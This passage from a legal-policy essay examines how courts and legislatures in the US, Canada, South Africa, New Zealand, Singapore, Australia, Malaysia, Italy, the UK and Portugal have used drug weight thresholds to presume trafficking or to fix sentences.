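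The Court also relied on 60 years of trials, in which thousands of defendants would have gained by showing that some heroin was made in America. The Court knew of none who had produced substantial evidence of this. It concluded that anyone who dealt in heroin would know the drug was foreign, and that the inference was strong enough to meet even the criminal standard of proof beyond reasonable doubt.

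Cocaine was different because American companies made it lawfully for medical use, and some of it was stolen. Turner's cocaine could have been American, so the Court reversed his conviction and removed ten years from his sentence.

But its own figures make this hard to explain by probability alone. Customs officers seized between 1.44 and 17.71 kilograms of cocaine a year at the borders. Officials thought this was no more than about a tenth of what smugglers tried to bring in, which implies a total of at least 14 to 177 kilograms a year.

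| Annual amounts behind the *Turner* decision | Heroin | Cocaine |
|---|---|---|
| Lawful American production | None | 609 kg (1966) |
| Smuggled, by official estimates | About 1,500 kg | At least 14–177 kg |
| Possible illegal supply from American sources | About 11 kg, leaving out codeine | 2.8–6.2 kg stolen |
| Smuggled share of the illegal supply | Over 99% | Roughly 70–98% |

Even the lowest of these figures for smuggling and the highest for theft imply that about 70% of illegal cocaine was foreign, which makes a foreign source comfortably more likely than not. The Court pointed out that lawful production was much greater than smuggling, but most lawful cocaine presumably stayed in legal hands and could not have ended up in Turner's package. The government had conceded that the presumption failed for an amount as small as his, so nobody argued about the figures.

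The justices may have distrusted the estimates, or thought that a dealer might not know where his cocaine came from. Or "substantial assurance" may require much more than 51%. The test is less precise than it sounds because they never said how much more.

The part of *Turner* most relevant to drug weights concerns a tax law that allowed juries to treat possession of a drug without tax stamps as evidence that the defendant had bought, sold or distributed it illegally. The Court said that merely possessing heroin falls far short of proving distribution. It was satisfied that Turner was a heroin dealer because he had 275 bags of it packed for individual customers. His 14.68 grams of cocaine mixture, by contrast, could have been entirely for his own use. In New South Wales, that much of the mixture would be nearly five times the trafficable quantity, and the law would presume that he meant to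 supply it.

The government also suggested that the presumption might still be valid for sellers with much larger amounts of cocaine, because nobody could have stolen that much from legal suppliers. The Court did not decide the question, but the suggestion shows how a weight threshold can strengthen a presumption, since an inference that is weak for 15 grams may be strong for 15 kilograms.

Justice Black, joined by Justice Douglas, dissented and would have set aside the heroin conviction for smuggling as well. The prosecution had to prove that Turner had the heroin, that someone had imported it illegally and that he knew this, but it offered evidence only of possession. Black accepted that Congress could define crimes largely as it liked, but he thought the government had to prove every element at trial, however likely the inference from possession was.

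Congress replaced these laws later in 1970 as part of a general overhaul of federal drug law. The new offence of possessing drugs with intent to distribute did not depend on smuggling and carried no presumption, so prosecutors had to prove intent to the jury. The two judgments also helped people who had already been convicted. In *United States v. Liguori*, the U.S. Court of Appeals applied them to earlier cases, including Liguori's own 1966 conviction over half a grain of cocaine (about 32 milligrams).

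### Canada, where any amount was enough

In 1981, police approached a 23-year-old construction worker named David Oakes outside a tavern in London, Ontario. He had eight one-gram vials of hashish oil and $619.45 in cash, according to LawNow, a Canadian legal magazine. Oakes said the oil was for his own use and the money came from a workers' compensation cheque.

Under section 8 of the Narcotic Control Act, the prosecution only had to prove that Oakes possessed a narcotic, of any weight. Oakes then had to prove, on the balance of probabilities, that he did not intend to traffic in it. If he failed, he was guilty of an offence with a maximum sentence of life imprisonment.

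In *R. v. Oakes* (1986), the Supreme Court of Canada held that section 8 of the Narcotic Control Act violated the presumption of innocence in the Charter of Rights and Freedoms. The section required people caught with drugs to prove that they probably did not intend to traffic them, so someone who raised only a reasonable doubt would be imprisoned as a trafficker.

The government could still defend the law, because section 1 of the Charter allows reasonable limits on rights. The judges devised a test for whether a limit is reasonable, now called the *Oakes* test, which the Department of Justice Canada's *Section 1* summarises. The government must have a pressing and substantial goal, and its means must be proportionate, which requires that they be rationally connected to the goal, restrict the right as little as possible and do no more harm than good.

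Suppressing the drug trade was clearly an important enough goal. But section 8 failed on rational connection, because it would be irrational to infer an intention to traffic from a very small quantity of drugs. The judges therefore did not consider whether a milder rule would have been enough.

Oakes's own quantity was not negligible, and the cash looked suspicious. The court struck the law down mainly because it could also presume that someone with much less was trafficking. A minimum weight would have answered that objection, and the court did not decide whether a presumption that began at, say, 100 grams could have survived. Parliament never tried one, and when it replaced the Narcotic Control Act in 1996, it kept the offence of possession for the purpose of trafficking but did not include a presumption. Courts now use the Oakes test far beyond drug law, and LawNow counts more than 1,700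 written decisions applying it.

### South Africa's 115 grams

Under a South African rule dating from 1954, courts had to presume that anyone with more than 115 grams of dagga (cannabis) was dealing in it "until the contrary is proved". Some later summaries put the figure at 150 grams, but the Constitutional Court's judgment in *S v Bhulwana; S v Gwadiso* (1995) quotes 115 from the statute.

Police had found 850 grams on Bhulwana and 444.7 grams on Gwadiso, in separate incidents in 1994. Magistrates convicted both of dealing and fined them R500 and R600. The judges who reviewed the cases thought neither conviction could stand without the presumption, even though Bhulwana had more than seven times the threshold.

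The state tried to save the rule by arguing that it imposed only an evidential burden. Under an evidential burden, the accused must point to evidence that raises a reasonable doubt, which the prosecution must then overcome. Section 29 in New South Wales imposes a heavier burden, called a legal burden. The hypothetical New South Wales defendant, whose heroin had a 40% chance of being for his own use, loses under a legal burden but would win under an evidential one.

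The Constitutional Court of South Africa held that "proved" meant a legal burden, as South African judges had held for decades. The rule therefore breached the presumption of innocence, and the court found the breach unjustified. Fighting drug trafficking was urgent, but it was not clear that the presumption helped, and there seemed to be no logical connection between possessing 115 grams and dealing.

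The South African court's phrase "no logical connection" is probably too strong. At half a gram each, 115 grams is about 230 joints, and a person with that many is surely more likely to be a dealer than a person with five. But there was no reason to think that most people above that weight were dealers. The American judges in *Leary* had looked for figures of this kind, while the South African court treated the problem as one of logic.

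The Constitutional Court of South Africa struck down the presumption with effect from the day of the judgment. The court could have kept it in force while Parliament wrote a replacement, but saw no need, because the state could convict dealers without it. The court also struck down a companion rule that presumed dealing in other drugs from possession alone.

At least one magistrate applied the presumption long after it was declared unconstitutional. In May 2023, he convicted Celucolo Mkhonza of dealing based on the weight of the dagga Mkhonza was carrying, 3.26 kilograms. A higher court set the conviction aside the following year, according to Daily Maverick's *Judge sets aside dagga conviction owing to law declared unconstitutional 30 years* (2024). By then, nobody could tell the judge whether Mkhonza had paid his R5,000 fine or started serving the alternative sentence of 24 months in jail.

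South Africa's Parliament eventually took a different approach to quantity in the *Cannabis for Private Purposes Act, 2024* (2024). The Act makes possessing more than a maximum amount of cannabis a separate offence and contains no new presumption of dealing. The offence carries up to five years in prison, compared with up to ten for dealing. Ministers are to set the maximum by regulation, and a draft put it at 750 grams, according to BusinessTech's *New cannabis laws in South Africa* (2026). People convicted of dealing in cannabis based on a presumption will be able to apply to have their records erased. In September 2026, the framework was still not fully in effect.

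The draft limit avoids the problem in *Bhulwana* because punishing possession of the amount itself requires no inference. However, it also removes a defence. A woman with 800 grams could once try to prove that she was not a dealer, but under the draft limit she is guilty even if nobody disputes that she meant to smoke it all. Parliament has replaced a rebuttable presumption with an irrebuttable threshold, though the threshold is set at a much higher weight and carries a lower maximum penalty.

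### New Zealand, where the court had to apply the rule

The New Zealand Supreme Court heard a similar challenge in *Hansen v R* (2007). The Misuse of Drugs Act 1975 presumed that anyone with at least 28 grams of cannabis, or 100 cannabis cigarettes, had it for supply "until the contrary is proved". Hansen asked the court to read that phrase as imposing an evidential burden, so that he would only have to raise a reasonable doubt.

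A majority agreed with him that the rule unjustifiably breached the presumption of innocence, because a jury with a reasonable doubt about supply could still have to convict. But all five judges dismissed his appeal. They did not think "proved" could mean "raised a doubt", and New Zealand's Bill of Rights is an ordinary statute that forbids courts to set aside other Acts. Parliament was free to ignore the finding, and it kept the rule.

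*Hansen* limits what we can infer about legislatures from the other judgments. Judges in Canada and South Africa removed the presumption themselves, but the New Zealand judges in *Hansen* could only criticise it, and it survived.

### The case for making the accused explain

The strongest judicial defence of drug presumptions is *Ong Ah Chuan v Public Prosecutor*, decided in 1980 by the Privy Council in London, then Singapore's final court of appeal. Singapore law presumed that anyone possessing more than 2 grams of heroin was trafficking, and the penalty for trafficking in more than 15 grams was death. Ong had about 210 grams, and the judges heard his appeal together with that of a man who had more than a kilogram.

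Lord Diplock, who gave the judgment, began by saying that unless the accused confesses, courts normally infer his intent from what he did. If the police catch a man moving far more heroin than he could need for himself and he has no plausible explanation, a court will conclude that he meant to pass it on, whether or not a statute requires it to. On this view, the presumption only puts into statute an inference that judges already make.

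Lord Diplock also pointed out that the accused knows the purpose of his act better than anybody. A man with heroin in his car has already broken the law, and the only remaining question is whether he is guilty of trafficking or only of possession. Lord Diplock saw nothing unfair in asking him to prove, on the balance of probabilities, that he did not intend to traffic the drug. The 2-gram threshold was also many times the daily dose of a typical addict in Singapore, so most people carrying more than that were likely to be traffickers.

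This is a better case than the Canadian or South African governments could make, because Canada had no minimum weight and South Africa could not explain the one it had. It also concerns the same difficulty that made Australian police and prosecutors want to keep deemed supply.

But the Australian drafting committee's point about marginal cases applies here too. Ong had more than 100 times the threshold, and a court would very likely have convicted him without the statute. For a user with 3 grams, the inference of trafficking is not irresistible. A daily dose is also a poor measure for users who stock up, as Australian surveys suggest some do.

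Defendants in other kinds of cases also know their own purpose. A man accused of theft knows better than anyone whether he meant to return the bicycle, but the prosecution still has to prove that he didn't mean to. The U.S. Supreme Court had rejected the argument from the defendant's own knowledge in *Turner* for a related reason. If possession alone is too little evidence to convict, and the law allows a conviction when the defendant stays silent, then his silence substitutes for proof the prosecution failed to provide.

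The courts disagreed partly because their constitutions differed. Canada's Charter and South Africa's constitution expressly guarantee the presumption of innocence, while Singapore's constitution provided only that nobody would lose life or liberty "save in accordance with law". Lord Diplock read this phrase as including basic rules of natural justice, but he thought American decisions were of little help in identifying them. Singapore has kept the presumption of trafficking, and its prosecutors choose their charges with the statutory weights in mind.

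### When one presumption rests on another

A presumption of trafficking usually applies only once the prosecution has proved that the accused had the drugs and knew about them. Some laws presume possession and knowledge too. If the prosecution proves only that the drugs were in a woman's suitcase, for example, these laws presume that she knowingly possessed them, and then presume from the possession and the weight that she was trafficking.

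Errors compound when presumptions are stacked in this way. Suppose that 70% of travellers with drugs in their luggage know about them, and that 70% of those who know are traffickers. Each inference is more likely than not to be right, so each could pass the American test. But only 49% of the travellers are knowing traffickers (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49), so the combined inference is wrong slightly more often than right. Travellers who knew nothing would also struggle to rebut it, because they would have to prove that they didn't know what was in their own bags.

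Australia's High Court considered the inference from quantity to trafficking in *Momcilovic v The Queen* (2011). Police had found several hundred grams of a methamphetamine mixture in Vera Momcilovic's Melbourne flat. Her partner, who also lived there, said the drugs were his, and she said she had not known about them. Victorian law treated an occupier as possessing any drugs on the premises unless she satisfied the court otherwise, and possession of a trafficable quantity was evidence of trafficking. The trial judge let the prosecution use both rules, so the jury could convict her of trafficking without being sure she knew the drugs were there.

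The High Court quashed the conviction and ordered a new trial. Most of the judges interpreted the statute to mean that the rule about occupiers did not extend to the trafficking charge, for which the prosecution had to prove possession in the ordinary way. Victoria kept both rules, but prosecutors can no longer combine them.

Malaysia's Federal Court had reached a similar result in 1998. Malaysian law presumed trafficking when the accused was "found in possession" of more than a set weight, and the court held that judges could not "find" possession merely by presuming it. Parliament overrode the decision in 2014 by adding section 37A to the Dangerous Drugs Act, which expressly allowed one presumption to support the other.

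The judges could not avoid that through interpretation, so in *Alma Nudo Atenza v Public Prosecutor* (2019) they turned to the constitution. The appellants, both sentenced to death, were a Filipino woman with about 2.5 kilograms of methamphetamine in her luggage and a Thai woman with cocaine in hers. The presumption of trafficking began at 50 grams for methamphetamine.

All nine judges held that section 37A was invalid. It left the accused to disprove both knowledge and trafficking, which created a real risk that a court would convict despite serious doubts about each. Malaysia's constitution, like Singapore's, does not mention the presumption of innocence, but the Federal Court found it in the guarantee of life and liberty. Lord Diplock had not read Singapore's similar wording that way. The judges replaced the trafficking convictions with convictions for possession, and the women went to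 prison instead of facing execution. Prosecutors can still use either presumption on its own.

### A sound inference and a fair burden

These courts were answering two questions that are easily confused. The first was whether people who possess more than the threshold quantity are usually traffickers. The second was whether, even if so, the law may require the accused to prove that they were not trafficking.

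The Canadian judges distinguished most clearly between whether the inference was rational and whether it respected the presumption of innocence. In *Oakes*, they held that a rational connection between possession and trafficking was not enough to satisfy the presumption of innocence, because one fact can make another likely without proving it beyond reasonable doubt. They considered the connection only afterwards, when they asked whether the breach was justified.

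The American majority focused on whether the inference was sound, which it could do partly because the law in *Turner* did not formally shift the burden of proof. The judge had told the jurors that they could infer guilt from possession but did not have to, and that Turner did not need to present any evidence. Justice Black thought this made little difference in practice, since a defendant who said nothing could expect to be convicted.

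A quantity threshold can support a sound inference of trafficking and still put the burden of proof in the wrong place. Suppose 95 of every 100 people who possess more than a given weight are traffickers. The inference is much stronger than *Leary* requires, but the other five have to prove their innocence, and some may fail. Raising the weight further would reduce the number of people in this position, but those who remained would still have to prove their innocence. Only a change in the burden would relieve them of that, for example by asking the accused only to raise a reasonable doubt and leaving the rest to the prosecution.

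Shifting the burden of proof also matters more when the person has more to lose. The defendants in these cases faced prison or death, and they were often poor. A company that has to show a regulator why its product does not need extra supervision has a much weaker claim to the presumption of innocence, but it can still ask for evidence that products over the threshold are usually dangerous.

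## Italy, the United Kingdom and Portugal: a presumption repealed, one abandoned and one avoided

In Canada and South Africa, judges removed presumptions of trafficking based on drug quantity. In Italy, voters removed one, and in the United Kingdom, ministers dropped one that Parliament had passed at their request. Portugal also used quantity to divide drug cases, but not to presume trafficking. These histories bear on whether police and prosecutors need such a presumption at all, a question the courts mostly did not address.

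### Italy's single day

In 1990 Italy set its threshold at one "average daily dose" of each drug. The EMCDDA describes these fixed quantities as the boundary between a minor offence and a serious one. Hughes and colleagues call the rule a deemed supply law, but if weight alone determined the offence, the rule was closer to an irrebuttable threshold than to the Australian presumption.

A threshold of one day's supply was so low that people exceeded it if they bought enough heroin on a Friday for the weekend, or bought for several days at once to avoid meeting a dealer every day.

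Hughes and colleagues, citing the Italian campaigner Grazia Zuffa, report a large rise in the number of users imprisoned as traffickers. Three people whom the law deemed suppliers, none with a criminal record, killed themselves. Judges and the public turned against the law, and about 55% of voters chose to repeal the thresholds in a referendum in April 1993. After that, possessing any amount of drugs for personal use was an administrative offence, and prosecutors had to prove supply using other evidence as well as the quantity. The EMCDDA mentions cases in which people with large quantities received only administrative penalties because the court was satisfied that they weren't dealing.

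Hughes and colleagues give no figures for the rise in imprisonment. The Italian justice ministry's year-end counts put the prison population at about 26,000 in 1990 and about 50,000 in 1993, which fits their account. But the 1990 count was unusually low because of an amnesty and a pardon that year, and the state was imprisoning more people in its campaign against the Mafia. At the end of 1994, more than a year after the referendum, the prison population was still about 51,000. If the daily-dose rule had caused most of the increase, its repeal should have brought the number down at least a little.

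Parliament brought quantity limits back in 2006, at higher levels. Hughes and colleagues call this a return to deemed supply and say it caused another large increase in prisoners, most of them minor offenders. The term "deemed supply" is a little too strong, because the 2006 law punished people whose drugs appeared not to be exclusively for their own use, based on the quantity (particularly if it exceeded a ministerial limit), the packaging or other circumstances. The law also gave cannabis the same penalties as heroin, 6 to 20 years in prison, so the number of minor cannabis offenders in prison could have risen even without the thresholds.

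The prison counts are even harder to interpret for this period. The number of prisoners rose from about 39,000 at the end of 2006 to about 68,000 four years later, but much of the rise was a return to the old level, because a collective pardon in the summer of 2006 had released more than 20,000 people.

Hughes and colleagues describe calls to abolish the 2006 law as unheeded, but Italy's Constitutional Court had struck it down in February 2014, before they published. Parliament had added the drug provisions while converting an emergency decree that dealt largely with the Winter Olympics in Turin, and the court held that it could not use that procedure for unrelated matters. The ruling did not turn on the quantities or the presumption of innocence. It revived the older law as the referendum had left it, without a quantity limit. A few months later Parliament restored maximum amounts again,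 this time as an indicative threshold, plainly one of several circumstances for deciding whether drugs are for personal use.

### The British presumption that never took effect

In February 2002 Andrew Turner, a British MP, asked the government to treat possession of a significant quantity of drugs as evidence of intent to supply. Bob Ainsworth, a Home Office minister, refused. According to the parliamentary record, he said that dealers do not always carry large quantities, that the circumstances of an arrest matter more, and that a threshold would limit enforcement against dealers. He said the police agreed.

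Less than three years later, the same government proposed a threshold because, it said, dealers were escaping conviction by claiming they had bought in bulk for their own use. The impact assessment from December 2004, reprinted in the Home Office's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Crime and Disorder Act 1998 (Intervention Orders) Order* (2006), started from the 5,980 convictions for possession with intent to supply in 2002. Officials assumed that the new rule would add 2.5%, 5% or 10%, or between 150 and 598 convictions a year. They expected half of those convicted to go to prison, at a cost of up to £8.1 million a year. Under the heading of social costs they wrote "None", which left out the harm to users wrongly convicted as dealers.

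Parliament passed the *Drugs Act 2005* in April 2005, in the last days before a general election. Under section 2, a court or jury "must assume" intent to supply if the accused had at least a prescribed amount. The rule was much weaker than this wording suggests because, according to the Act's explanatory notes, the presumption would not apply once anyone produced evidence that the accused might not have intended to supply the drugs. The prosecution would then have to prove intent beyond reasonable doubt, as before. Hansen argued unsuccessfully for the same evidential burden in New Zealand.

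The Act left the amounts to later regulations. In November 2005 the Home Office (2005) sent out a consultation letter proposing figures it had taken from an informal agreement between one English police force and its local prosecutors. For most drugs it proposed one limit for loose material and another for wraps, the small packets in which dealers sell them. In June 2006 the Guardian obtained a later draft with very different numbers, which Drug War Chronicle's *Europe* (2006) reported.

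| Drug | November 2005, loose | November 2005, packaged | June 2006 draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heroin | 7 g | 10 wraps of 0.1 g | 2 g |
| Crack cocaine | 7 g | 10 wraps of 0.1 g | 2 g |
| Cocaine powder | 7 g | 10 wraps of 1 g | 2 g |
| Ecstasy | 10 tablets | | 5 tablets |
| Amphetamine | 14 g | 10 wraps of 1 g | 14 g |
| Cannabis resin | 113 g | 10 pieces | 5 g |
| Cannabis leaf | 500 g | 20 bags | 5 g |

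The proposed limit for cannabis leaf fell to a hundredth of the original in about six months. The government's Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs preferred 28 grams and warned that such low limits would cause problems for the police. Nobody had learned anything in those months that could justify a hundredfold change in the estimate of what a cannabis user keeps at home, but newspapers had attacked the first figures as far too generous. UKCIA's *The Limits of Possession*, a page by cannabis campaigners, quotes a Telegraph headline about new limits that would "allow 500 'joints' for personal use".

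The packaged limits tried to use a better indicator than weight, since a person with many small packets is more likely to be selling them, but they were carelessly set. Ten one-gram wraps of cocaine weigh 10 grams, which was already over the 7-gram limit for loose powder. Ten wraps of heroin came to only a gram, so the limit would have treated a user who bought ten small wraps the same as the dealer who sold them.

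### Tolerance, purity and bulk buying

Critics of the plan thought no set of numbers would work. Hughes and colleagues list the main reasons. People who have used heroin for years can need far more of it than beginners, so an amount that lasts one person a week may last another only a day. Purity also varies, but the consultation letter gave weights without adjusting for it. Seven grams of powder at 20% purity (1.4 grams of the drug) would have triggered the presumption, while 6 grams at 60% (3.6 grams of the drug) would not.

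Bulk buying was the most awkward problem because both sides relied on it. Officials saw it as a dealer's excuse, while drug charities saw it as something users really do. Australian surveys later supported the charities, at least for ecstasy, but a dealer could still use the excuse falsely.

The Law Society, which represents solicitors, also objected. It thought the presumption would have "little legitimate effect" but might allow miscarriages of justice, according to *Does ANYONE know about clause 2 of the Drugs Act being axed?* (2006) by Transform, which campaigns for drug law reform. Police chiefs expected dealers to carry just under the limit. The Home Office's *Post-Legislative Assessment of the Drugs Act 2005* (2010) records fears that police would not pursue cases below the limit energetically, even where there was good evidence of dealing, and that the public would think small amounts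 were legal. The Telegraph headline suggests that the second fear was reasonable.

Only 36 organisations, most of them police forces, answered the consultation, according to *Drug Thresholds Abandoned!* (2006) by KFx, a drugs consultancy that had opposed the plan. On 13 October 2006, the day it announced stricter controls on methamphetamine, the government also announced that it would not bring section 2 into force. Hardly anyone noticed the decision, and Transform points out that more than a month later a barrister writing in the New Statesman was still warning readers about the coming cannabis threshold. Parliament repealed the section in 2009, with effect from January 2010.

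### How many cases depend on weight alone

The most relevant reason here for dropping the presumption is that it would rarely have made a difference. According to Hughes and colleagues, the Home Office stated in 2006 that a negligible number of cases would have no evidence of trafficking except the quantity. If police nearly always also find scales, small bags, cash or messages from customers, prosecutors can prove intent without a presumption.

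Officials made this judgement without a count to support it. In its 2010 assessment the Home Office still listed the small number of such cases among things that people had "hypothesised". According to KFx, the department admitted that it did not record how much cannabis police found on people, so it could not say how many of them the presumption would affect. The judgement also conflicts with the forecast of 150 to 598 extra convictions that the department had used to justify the bill. At least one of the two estimates was badly wrong, and neither came from case files.

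Such cases are also hard to count. If the police find a large amount of a drug but no other evidence of supply, a prosecutor without a presumption may charge simple possession, because a supply charge would probably fail. Those cases don't appear among supply prosecutions, so someone who looked only at supply prosecutions would find very few that rested on weight, and would underestimate how often the presumption could be used.

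The police evidence is better because officers would know about the dealers who got away. The Association of Chief Police Officers told the Home Office that doing without thresholds would not harm policing, and that existing tactics were enough to bring dealers to justice. Police forces seldom turn down a power that would make convictions easier, so their view deserves some credence. Australian police said almost the opposite when the drafters of the Model Criminal Code proposed to abolish deemed supply, but they had relied on the presumption for about twenty years, while the British police had never had it. Police may come to need a presumption mainly because they have it, since officers who can get a conviction based on the weight of the drugs have less reason to look for other evidence of dealing, such as scales.

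The evidential burden may also have made the British rule hardly worth having. Another reason the Home Office gave for abandoning the presumption was that defendants would often produce enough evidence to displace it. A user could do so by giving a believable account of his habit, but a dealer who lied convincingly could do the same. Because defendants could displace it more easily, the rule would have been much fairer to the accused than section 29 in New South Wales, but also much less useful to the police.

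### Portugal's ten days

Portugal's law 30/2000 removed criminal penalties for possessing drugs for personal use, up to the amount an average person takes in ten days. The police send people within that limit to a "commission for the dissuasion of drug addiction", which handles the case administratively. Cases above the limit go to the criminal justice system.

An ordinance from 1996 fixes the daily amounts. The EMCDDA gives them as 0.1 grams for heroin, 0.2 for cocaine, 0.5 for hashish and 2.5 for marijuana, so the ten-day limits are 1, 2, 5 and 25 grams. The first British proposal for cannabis leaf was 200 days' supply by this measure, and the second was two days' supply.

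Someone has to decide what a daily dose is before a threshold can be set in doses, even though such a threshold sounds more scientific than one in grams. In 2001 Spain's Supreme Court defined a "notably large" quantity, which brings a heavier sentence for trafficking, as 500 daily doses. It used dose figures from the National Toxicology Institute, which put a cocaine addict's usual daily amount at 1.5 grams. That is more than seven times the Portuguese figure, and an addict using cocaine at that rate would finish Portugal's ten-day supply in 32 hours. The Spanish figure for hashish is ten times the Portuguese one. Differences in purity may explain part of the gap, and addicts take more than the average user.

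Portugal used its number in a more original way. The ten-day limit separated an administrative matter from a crime, not users from traffickers. Some Portuguese scholars read it as only an indication of purpose, so someone under the limit could still be a trafficker and someone over it could still be a user. This left a gap in the law. A woman with 1.2 grams of heroin that everyone agreed was for her own use was over the limit for the administrative route, but she was not a trafficker, and the 2000 law seemed to have repealed the old crime of consumption except for growing plants.

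The Supreme Court of Justice closed the gap in 2008, in a ruling later summarised in a Socialist Party bill (PS). It held that the old crime still applied to anyone who possessed more than ten days' supply for personal use. The woman with 1.2 grams therefore faced prosecution and a maximum of one year in prison or a fine. Proving personal use would not return her case to the commission, so the threshold was irrebuttable in that sense. But the crime was consumption, and the court did not presume that she meant to sell. A mistake at the threshold had far less serious consequences for a user in Portugal than for one in Sydney.

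### The 2023 amendment

Parliament changed the rule in Law 55/2023, of 8 September 2023. Under the new article 40, as reproduced by the law firm Dantas Rodrigues, acquiring or possessing drugs for one's own use is now an administrative offence whatever the amount. Possessing more than ten days' supply "constitui indício" (is an indication) that the purpose may not be consumption. On its wording, this is an indicative threshold, and the "may" makes it a cautious one.

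Not all lawyers read the whole reform that way. *Alteracao ao Regime de Combate a Droga*, a note by the large Lisbon law firm PLMJ, says that a person with more than ten days' supply avoids the criminal route if it is shown that the drugs are exclusively for personal use, and calls this an inversion of the burden of proof. If the accused must show this, the amendment works like a rebuttable presumption, even though the statute uses the word "indication".

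The amendment also made the court's decision more consequential for users. Before 2023, a user with more heroin than the threshold was guilty of a minor crime. The amendment removed that middle category for possession, so the court must now choose between an administrative matter and trafficking. A user is better off than before if the judge believes the drugs were for personal use, but may be considerably worse off otherwise.

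The Constitutional Court examined the bill before it became law, but only on the President's question of whether Parliament should have consulted the autonomous regions of Madeira and the Azores. On 29 August 2023 the court found that the matter did not specifically concern them, according to RTP Madeira's *TC justifica decisão dizendo que matéria não diz respeito às regiões autónomas* (2023). The decree also provided for periodic updates to the rules, as recorded in Corte Constitucional (2023), a Spanish translation of the judgment. Such updates are a sensible precaution because Portugal's daily doses date from 1996.

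Lawyers have since argued about how to treat people caught before the change. *A Lei n.º 55/2023 de 8 de setembro*, by the judge Maria Inês Godinho (2024), sets out the competing theories. On one view, these people benefit from the milder new law and face only the administrative penalty. On another, nobody can punish them, because their conduct is no longer a crime and was not an administrative offence when it took place. No ruling appears to have settled how strong the new indication is or who has to disprove it.

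### Sixteen countries without a presumption

A 2003 EMCDDA review of the laws of the fifteen EU members and Norway found that none treated quantity alone as effectively proving intent. Nine countries' laws mentioned a "small" quantity for personal use without defining it, leaving prosecutors and judges to decide based on all the circumstances. Only the Netherlands, Portugal, Finland and some German states had set a precise figure. Greece had moved further from a weight-based test in 1993, when it replaced "a small quantity" with a quantity that demonstrably serves only the user's own needs.

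Denmark came closest to a presumption. When prosecutors there could not otherwise prove dealing, they relied on the amount to decide whether to keep the charge of possession with intent to sell. These countries would not infer intent from quantity alone, but quantity still affected the sentence nearly everywhere. In Austria, possessing 3 grams of pure heroin made an offence "serious", and 25 times as much raised the maximum prison term from 10 to 15 years.

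International law did not push them either way. The UN's drug agencies neither require nor promote presumptions based on quantity, according to TNI.

The EMCDDA review is good evidence that a country can prosecute traffickers without deemed supply, because so many were doing it. This casts doubt on the Australian drafters' claim that the presumption was "unavoidable". But the review compared legal texts and had no figures for how many dealers went free in these countries or how many users were convicted as dealers, so it cannot show that an indicative threshold leads to fewer mistakes than a presumption. No government has tested this by applying a presumption in some regions and not others. Italy's four rule changes might have been a rough substitute for an experiment, but amnesties, pardons and new penalties came at about the same time.

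Leaving the matter to judgement also has the drawback that similar cases can be treated differently, which is easiest to see in Germany. German law let prosecutors drop a case if the quantity was "insignificant", and each state decided what that meant for cannabis. In Schleswig-Holstein, prosecutors had to drop cases involving up to 30 grams, while in Bavaria the limit was 6 grams. The Federal Constitutional Court told the states in 1994 to make their practice largely uniform, but in 2003 the federal government was still trying to get them to agree.

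## Fixed weights in the United States and Singapore, and charging around them

Under US federal law and the laws of Florida and Singapore, the weight of the drugs alone fixes the sentence, or even the name of the offence, whereas most European countries left judges to decide what a quantity meant. A defendant can dispute the weight, but once the court accepts it, showing that he was only a courier or an addict usually doesn't help him. These laws come closer to irrebuttable thresholds than any in Australia, and the penalty rises steeply at each cut-off weight.

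### Ten years for 50 grams

The U.S. Congress tied minimum prison sentences to drug weights in the Anti-Drug Abuse Act of 1986. A crack cocaine dealer faced at least five years for 5 grams and at least ten for 50 grams. For powder cocaine, the same minimums applied at 100 times those weights. Most crack defendants were black, so the 100-to-1 ratio hurt black defendants most. In August 2010, the Fair Sentencing Act raised the crack thresholds to 28 and 280 grams and left the powder thresholds unchanged, cutting the ratio to about 18 to 1.

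Prosecutors still have to prove intent to distribute, but after a conviction the weight sets the minimum sentence. A judge can go below that minimum only under special conditions, which generally require the defendant to cooperate with the government.

Congress apparently intended the ten-year minimum for "major" traffickers and the five-year minimum for "serious" ones. But an official report quoted by Drug Policy Facts found that 32.2% of couriers and 25.4% of mules were convicted of offences carrying these minimums. Weight is a poor guide to rank because a courier may carry kilograms for a small fee while his boss never touches the drugs. In an undated snapshot of federal drug traffickers, the U.S. Sentencing Commission reports that 6.2% received longer sentences for a leading role and 19.5% received shorter ones for a minor role.

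The weight that counts may also differ from the weight police seized. It covers all the drugs a defendant is responsible for trafficking, as Cody Tuttle (2025) explains in *Racial Disparities in Federal Sentencing*. Prosecutors can add amounts that an informant describes, or hold each member of a conspiracy responsible for the whole group's sales. If police seized nothing, the court estimates the quantity.

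### Weighing the paper

Even when the police have the drugs, the law has to define what to weigh. Richard Chapman and two other men sold 1,000 doses of LSD on ten sheets of blotter paper. The LSD weighed about 50 milligrams, far below the 1 gram that triggered a five-year minimum sentence, but the LSD and paper together weighed 5.7 grams. In *Chapman v. United States* (1991), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the paper counted because the statute referred to a "mixture or substance" containing the drug.

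Counting the filler makes some sense for heroin, since a dealer who dilutes it has more to sell, but putting LSD on paper doesn't create extra doses. Chapman's lawyer told the U.S. Supreme Court the government had agreed that dealers sell LSD by the dose, not by weight. At the strength of Chapman's doses, a dealer would need 20,000 doses of pure LSD to reach 1 gram, but only about 175 on Chapman's paper, or one on a sugar cube weighing more than a gram.

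The weight of the paper also varied. In another case, which the U.S. Department of Justice described in a court filing, 14,200 doses weighed 101 grams with their paper, about a quarter more per dose than Chapman's. The trial judge gave the defendant, a repeat offender, the 20-year minimum, but an appeals court later set the sentence aside.

The Sentencing Commission tried to fix the problem by giving every dose a standard weight in its guidelines. Under that method, a defendant named Neal had 4.58 grams, less than half the 10 grams needed for the higher minimum. But the U.S. Supreme Court ruled in *Neal v. United States* that the statute still required courts to count the actual weight of the paper. A laboratory can measure the combined weight of the drug and paper very precisely, but that weight depends mostly on the paper.

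### The cluster at 280 grams

In 1983, the legal scholar Frank Easterbrook imagined a rule under which officials prosecuted every cocaine sale above 50 grams and no others. He predicted that people would change their conduct to exploit the gaps. Tuttle, an economist at the University of Texas at Austin, used the 2010 reform to test whether officials had changed their own conduct in this way.

Bunching is hard to interpret at a round number like 50 or 100 grams, because people trade and estimate in round numbers anyway. The new crack threshold of 280 grams was more useful because almost no cases had fallen there before. Tuttle used Sentencing Commission records of 50,273 crack cases from 1999 to 2015, excluding those where the weight was missing, given only as a range, or at least a kilogram. Tuttle then compared the share of cases at 280 to 290 grams before and after the threshold moved.

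That share rose from about 0.5% before the change to 3.8% after it, and the increase of 3.3 percentage points amounts to roughly 300 of the 9,020 later cases. The roundness of the number alone does not explain the increase. StatsChat (2020), a statistics blog, points out that 280 grams is about ten ounces and so rounder than it looks, but that was also true in 2009, before the change.

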